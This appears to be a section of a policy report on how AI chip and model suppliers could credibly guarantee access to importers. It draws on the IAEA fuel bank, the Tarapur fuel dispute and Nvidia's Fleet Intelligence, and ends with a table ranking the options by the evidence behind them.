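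Technical guarantees of access might also replace some hosted services. Under flexHEG, a developer could send an encrypted copy of a model to approved chips in another country. The importer could use the copy privately but could not extract the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take the copy back. This would ease fears of another June suspension better than a contract would, and it would preserve more oversight than an open-weight model does. But the developer could not withdraw a model with a serious flaw, and the chips it requires do not exist yet.

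### The nuclear fuel bank

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs a reserve for importers that lose their supply of nuclear fuel. Its board approved the plan in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Since late 2019, the reserve in eastern Kazakhstan has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the kind that ordinary power reactors use. Donors including the United States, the European Union and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, contributed about $150 million.

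The agency owns the uranium and can sell it to a member state under these main conditions:

- The state has lost its supply for a power reactor in exceptional circumstances and cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source.
- It accepts inspection of all its nuclear material, and the agency has no unresolved concerns about its compliance.
- It will use the uranium only to produce power, and will not enrich it further.
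- It pays the market price in advance, so that the agency can refill the reserve.

The board set the conditions in advance so that no supplier could attach new political demands during a crisis. But the reserve protects only countries that already follow the non-proliferation rules. India could not have used it when it lost American fuel for Tarapur, because India refused inspection of all its sites. The equivalent for AI would protect an importer caught in a trade dispute, but not one that refused safety checks.

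The bank holds only 90 tonnes, enough to refuel one large reactor for about three years or ten for less than four months. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency also needed transit agreements with Russia and China.

No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank, perhaps because the market has worked well or because few countries in difficulty would qualify. The lack of known withdrawals also makes it hard to tell whether the bank has stopped any country from building an enrichment plant. The board did not require members to give up enrichment, and several states that abstained, including Brazil and Argentina, have their own enrichment programmes.

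An AI reserve would be harder to maintain because stored chips lose value quickly. A working data centre in a neutral country might be better. It could rent out its machines in normal times and give priority to members that had lost their supply. It would still contain American chips, so the US government would have to promise in advance not to restrict their use.

### Why importers may not believe a guarantee

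The strongest objection to all these guarantees is that a government can override a contract or expand a mechanism after importers have come to rely on it. Importers have seen this happen. Congress changed the terms of Tarapur's thirty-year fuel agreement halfway through, and in June 2026 a single letter overrode Anthropic's arrangements with its customers.

Fleet Intelligence shows how a mechanism can grow. Nvidia launched it as an optional maintenance tool and promised that customers could choose whether to use it. After less than a year of political pressure, the company now plans to require it of non-US neoclouds. Martin reports that Nvidia is also creating a team to test the national-security risks of its products, services and customers.

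Nvidia has not announced any change to its other promises, including that its chips have no kill switch. The case therefore confirms that a supplier can make a tool compulsory and give it a new purpose, but it doesn't show a tracking tool being turned into a way to disable chips. Published code would help customers notice such a change in the agent, though a customer that needs Nvidia's chips may not be able to refuse it.

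Even a modest annual chance of reversal adds up over a chip's life. If an importer sees a 10% chance each year that the supplier will withdraw a guarantee, it should put the chance of the guarantee lasting five years at only 59%.

Some limits on a supplier's shutdown powers are harder to reverse than others. A company can change a policy in a day and add a function to firmware with its next update. For lasting protection, an importer would need a say over updates, which could delay urgent security fixes. A supplier cannot add missing circuits to chips it has already delivered, so a limit in the silicon lasts until the importer buys new ones. Even a hardware limit may come too late to stop an importer from hedging. Europe continued with Galileo after the United States decided to leave the signal-degrading feature off future GPS satellites.

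Shared keys could stop one government from acting alone, but only when it uses the powers those keys control. Washington could still withhold replacement chips, stop firmware updates or order an American company to close an account. It could also pressure the other keyholders, most of which would probably depend on American chips themselves.

A guarantee is more believable if breaking it would hurt the supplier. Aarne and Petrie consider a mutual veto in which each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power. Few importers have comparable leverage, although the Netherlands has ASML and Japan makes important chip materials. For the rest, an agreement that covers many countries offers more protection, because Washington would offend all of them by breaking it.

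### Ranking the options by evidence

Nobody has measured whether any of these options makes AI importers hedge less. The ranking below reflects the available evidence, not how well each option might work. Options already in use with AI chips come first, then those with a close precedent elsewhere, then those nobody has tried.

| Option | Fear it answers | Enforcement given up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
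| 1. Location reports without a switch | Remote shutdown | Stopping a diverted chip | In use; some resellers accept it, but China remained suspicious |
| 2. Open-source agent run by the customer | Hidden data collection | Secret monitoring | In use, but no longer optional for some buyers |
| 3. Independent firmware audits | Hidden functions | Secrecy about the design | Britain's audits of Huawei gave only limited assurance |
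| 4. Reserve supply | A cut-off unrelated to safety | Leverage from short cut-offs | Exists for nuclear fuel, with no known withdrawals; never tried for AI |
| 5. Access treaty with a notice period | Sudden loss of chips or models | Speed and surprise | The Tarapur agreement failed; never tried for hosted AI models |
| 6. Consent from several states | Misuse by one government | Sole control | ICANN shares control of a key among individuals; never tried for AI chips |
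| 7. Long licences with grace periods | Shutdown without warning | Quick action against misuse | Never tried for AI chips |
| 8. Narrow triggers and protected uses | Being singled out, or losing essential services | Case-by-case decisions | Never tried for AI chips |
| 9. Compensation for a cut-off | Financial loss | Cheap cut-offs | Never tried for AI access |

Governments could test some of the untried options on hosted models without waiting for new chips. For example, the United States and four partners could agree that an order to suspend a model abroad must wait 30 days before taking effect, unless three of the five governments confirm an emergency. Importers could then see whether the United States followed the rule in a real dispute before they had to trust a similar arrangement in their own hardware.
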